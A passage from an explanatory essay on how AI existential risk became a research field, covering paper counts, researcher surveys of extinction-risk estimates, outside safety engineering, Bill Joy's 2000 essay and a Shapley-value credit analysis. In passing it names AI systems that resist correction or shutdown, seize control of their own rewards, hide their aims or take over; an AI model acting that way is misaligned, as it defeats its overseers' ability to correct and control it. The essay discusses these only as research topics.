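Most of the papers were also about something other than AI risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the peer-reviewed papers by the kind of danger they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example when a program misclassifies a blurred picture or learns from examples with the wrong labels. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, covers the early writers' favourite problems, including machines that resist correction or seize control of their own rewards and, in a few papers, superintelligence. The search method exaggerates this imbalance, because it picks up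 any paper with "robust" in its summary and leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Still, most of the growth since 2016 is evidence of interest in reliable software, and many of these researchers may never have thought about extinction.

Counts of people are rougher. In 2020 a member of the effective altruism movement counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and thought that 37 of them worked on safety full-time. The count leaves out people who published elsewhere, but it suggests that the specialist field was still tiny eight years after the breakthrough in image recognition. Applications to MATS, the training programme, later rose steeply. This fits the sceptics' account, but these people could apply only because someone had set up the programme.

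Press coverage is the least reliable measure, since a count of articles on AI and extinction includes those that mock the idea. A wave of coverage came in 2014 and 2015, when Hawking and Musk gave their warnings, and a much larger one came in 2023. A 2017 paper on when AI would outperform people was the 16th most discussed research paper in the world that year, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, but many of the reporters who covered it were probably more interested in jobs than in extinction.

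### What AI researchers believed

Surveys should be a better guide to whether scientists changed their minds. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe one from 1972, before Yudkowsky was born. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

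In a survey run in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was an existential catastrophe. The average for the catastrophe was 18%, but 72 of the 170 responses came from people who had attended AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised. Those respondents gave it an average of 24%, while 29 of the world's most-cited AI authors gave it 8%.

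Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has asked a similar question of people who publish in leading AI venues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, run two months after AlphaGo's victory. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The median was also 5% in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT (AI Impacts, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*), and in October 2023, when 2,778 people replied (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

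| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | Risk of a machine takeover | About half said negligible, most others substantial |
| 2012–13 | 29 highly cited AI authors | Existential catastrophe | Average 8% |
| 2012–13 | 72 people from AGI conferences | Existential catastrophe | Average 24% |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning authors | "Extremely bad" outcome | Median 5% |
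| 2022 | 738 machine learning authors | "Extremely bad" outcome | Median 5%, average 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | "Extremely bad" outcome | Median 5%, average 9% |

We have to compare averages with averages, because a few very worried people can raise an average without moving the median. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 2% and the average is almost 11%. The most comparable groups are the 29 highly cited authors surveyed in 2013, whose average was 8%, and the much larger group surveyed in 2023, whose average was 9%. The 2013 group is too small for a firm conclusion, and the questions differed a little, but there is no sign that the typical AI expert became much more worried about extinction during the decade in which the subject became respectable.

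The same researchers did change their minds about dates. In 2016 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The date was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later, after ChatGPT. Their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome meanwhile fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts had widened its survey from two venues to six, but people from the original two answered much like everyone else.

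The share of respondents who thought society should give safety research more priority also rose, from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Most of that rise had taken place by 2022, before ChatGPT but after AlphaGo and GPT-3.

The 5% may barely move partly because people choose it to mean "unlikely but possible". The estimates are certainly unreliable. When Grace and colleagues asked one group in 2023 for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar permanent loss of power, the median was 5%. When they asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10%, even though a disaster from one cause cannot be likelier than the same disaster from any cause. They also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

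Thomas Dietterich, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference as president of AAAI, refused to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from a "doomer" perspective and that asking questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. If many researchers had reacted like him, only the worried ones would have answered. AI Impacts replies that its invitation did not mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

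AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median estimate was also 5%. These people had not spent years reading LessWrong, so either a film or a news story had been enough to persuade them, or the risk seemed plausible as soon as someone asked. This supports one of the sceptics' points, that a researcher does not need the early writing to think there is a real chance of disaster.

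Perhaps many AI researchers privately thought for decades that the risk was real but small. That would fit what Holden Karnofsky heard about researchers who were afraid of seeming unserious. After 2012, researchers who held this view could say so at work, and a few could get money to study the risk.

Later surveys cannot extend the table. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) draws on 4,260 usable replies from 2024, but O'Donovan and colleagues distrust probability questions, so they asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry more about fake news. The respondents also aren't clearly more typical than those in AI Impacts' surveys. The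 reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the usable replies came from about 4% of the people invited.

At the other extreme, the audience at a Harvard event in 2026 gave a median of about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, along with changes to the question and two more years of progress. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the question to 241 language models, but they learnt from human writing, so their answers are not an independent check on people's opinions.

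### Safety work outside the community

Engineers were making machines safe long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare much of the research they reviewed to older work on aircraft and nuclear power. Making a program cope with a blurred picture, for example, is the same sort of problem as making a wing cope with a gust of wind. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a PhD student in Amsterdam, adds two examples that people in the community tended to overlook: a laboratory for safe autonomous systems at the University of York, and Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

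Some effective altruists argued around 2020 that this outside work was already at least comparable to their own, and that universities might eventually do far more. As a rough calculation, suppose that 90,000 academics work on AI and that 2% of their effort bears on problems that would also matter for very advanced systems. Since they aren't aiming at those systems, suppose also that an hour of that effort is worth a fifth of a specialist's hour. Together they would do as much as 90,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 = 360 specialists, several times as many as the community had.

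Critics of this argument thought it far too generous to academia. If people working on something else solve the hardest problems only by luck, an hour of their work might be worth a fiftieth of a specialist's. The 90,000 academics would then equal 36 specialists, about the number of full-time researchers on the Alignment Forum. The 2% is also a guess, so the calculation shows only that the contribution from outside work may have been large.

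Companies also had a commercial reason to work on alignment. Nobody will buy a cleaning robot that rips open the sofa to get at the dust, so its maker has to teach it what people want. A company that sells a chatbot has a similar problem. On this view, much of alignment research would have begun as soon as there were products that needed it, whatever anyone had written in 2001.

The commercial reason is weaker for machines that hide their aims or resist being switched off, because until recently no product could do either. Universities would not have filled the gap easily. The same commenter explains that authors at the main computer science venues are expected to demonstrate that something works or explain something that already happens. In 2010 no machine was resisting its operators, so a doctoral student had nothing to demonstrate or explain. Researchers who depended on those venues would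 probably have waited to take up the subject until machines began to misbehave in this way. The early writers had their best chance of making a difference on this subject, and the few papers on undesirable behaviour are the ones most like theirs.

### When a warning led nowhere

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was a famous engineer and had almost every advantage that Yudkowsky lacked. In April 2000 *Wired* published his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might all be able to copy themselves, so a single accident or malicious person could do enormous damage. Joy also feared that robots cleverer than people would replace us. The essay caused a public debate, but no research field on how to control AI grew out of it.

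One explanation is that Joy gave his readers nothing to research. He wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous technologies, and a young scientist who agreed with him could only campaign or choose another subject. Yudkowsky and his backers founded their institute three months later. They offered a technical problem and, in time, jobs, conferences and a website where people could argue about the problem.

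But the institute had little to show for its first ten years either. In 2000 AI could do so little that a warning about it was easy to ignore, with or without a research programme. Michie's poll supports this. Many of the people closest to the technology told him in 1972 that the risk of a takeover was substantial, and Good had recently proposed an association to study the safeguards, yet nobody founded a field.

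These cases suggest that neither a warning nor private concern among experts is enough to create an academic subject. Establishing AI risk as a subject seems to have required both an organised group with problems to work on and machines impressive enough to make other people listen. If so, the early writing and the progress in AI achieved more together than the sum of what each could have achieved alone, so it is hard to divide the credit between them.

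### Three ways to measure credit

The simplest measure of the early writing's effect is how many years it brought acceptance forward, which differs from one event to another. Hinton and Bengio spoke out within months of seeing the new language models, so the writing can hardly have made them do so much sooner. Russell's centre opened in 2016. If nobody would have funded such a centre until after ChatGPT, the early writers brought it forward by about seven years. That is close to the upper limit, because Russell had his own reasons for concern and might have found another donor. But his main donor was Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky had first heard of the problem through LessWrong and its writers, so the gain was probably several years.

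Counting in years is misleading if the writing also sped up AI. The community contributed something to both DeepMind and OpenAI, which together made four of the six advances described above. Suppose that without the early writing ChatGPT would have appeared in 2025 and alarmed scientists in 2026. The writing then brought their alarm forward by three years, to 2023, but it also brought AI progress forward by three years, so the scientists gained no extra time to prepare.

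A second measure is how much acceptance we would lose by taking one cause away. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the acceptance AI risk has today is 1, that the writing alone would have produced 0.2, and that the progress in AI alone would have produced 0.6. Without the writing, acceptance drops from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 0.4. Without the progress, it drops to 0.2, a loss of 0.8. Both figures are useful, but they add up to 1.2, so they cannot be shares of the credit.

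The Shapley share avoids this problem. To calculate it, we add the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and give each cause the average of what it contributes.

- If the writing comes first, it adds 0.2 and progress then adds the remaining 0.8.
- If progress comes first, it adds 0.6 and the writing then adds the remaining 0.4.

The writing's share is 0.3, the average of 0.2 and 0.4. Progress's share is the remaining 0.7, the average of 0.8 and 0.6.

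A sceptic would say that progress alone would have produced 0.9. The table shows how this changes the result.

| | Progress alone produces 0.6 | Progress alone produces 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if we remove the writing | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Loss if we remove progress | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley share of the writing | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Shapley share of progress | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The writing's share falls by half, and the loss from removing it falls by three quarters. If an admirer of the writing assumes that progress alone would have produced only 0.3, the writing's Shapley share is 0.45. So most of the disagreement is about how much progress alone would have produced, which nobody can observe.

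The writing's share also depends on how we list the causes. Suppose we split progress into better chips and better algorithms, and assume that neither is of any use without the other. We now have three causes, which can be added in six orders. The writing adds 0.2 in the four orders where it comes first or second and 0.4 in the two where it comes last, so its share drops from 0.3 to about 0.27, even though the history is the same. If the writing helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started, "progress alone" has to mean the slower progress that would have happened without that help, which lowers the figure for progress alone and raises the writing's share.

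The estimates should also differ by kind of acceptance. Progress alone would surely have produced nearly all the research on noisy data that we see, but much less of the research on machines that resist being switched off, at least before 2022. It would also have produced a large share of the alarm among famous scientists, judging by the reasons they gave.

### What changed besides the timing

If the early writing had never existed and scientists had still become alarmed in 2023, they might have been alarmed about something else. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues gives some idea of what researchers worry about when nobody suggests a danger to them. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. A government that took its list of dangers from these researchers would have put extinction close to the bottom. The comparison is imperfect because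 by 2024 everyone in the survey had lived through the debate about extinction, and some may have been reacting against it. The idea of a machine takeover would also have been around, as it was when Michie took his poll, but people might have treated it as a subject for films and had no name such as "alignment" for the technical problem behind it.

The early writers and their successors also influenced what newcomers studied. The Amsterdam student reports that, amid the public interest of 2023, one member of the university's faculty was planning a course including scalable oversight, and four others were reading about existential risk with an open mind. Their interest followed the excitement about ChatGPT, as the sceptics would expect. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers from the community's network helped to write, had included scalable oversight among its five problems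 in 2016, so the new teacher did not have to invent a syllabus.

Different experts would also have been available. Governments that wanted experts in 2023 could hire from a group that had been thinking about loss of control for years. Without that group, they might have turned to places like the York laboratory, whose engineers would have brought the methods of aviation, where a manufacturer has to list the ways a plane can fail and deal with each before anyone may fly in it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would welcome more of this approach. It works well when engineers can foresee the failures but would be harder to apply to a machine that finds strategies nobody has thought of.

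The community was less ready for the academics who now wanted to join it. The Amsterdam student advised its members to turn the most important ideas from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum into papers, because academics mostly wouldn't read forum posts.
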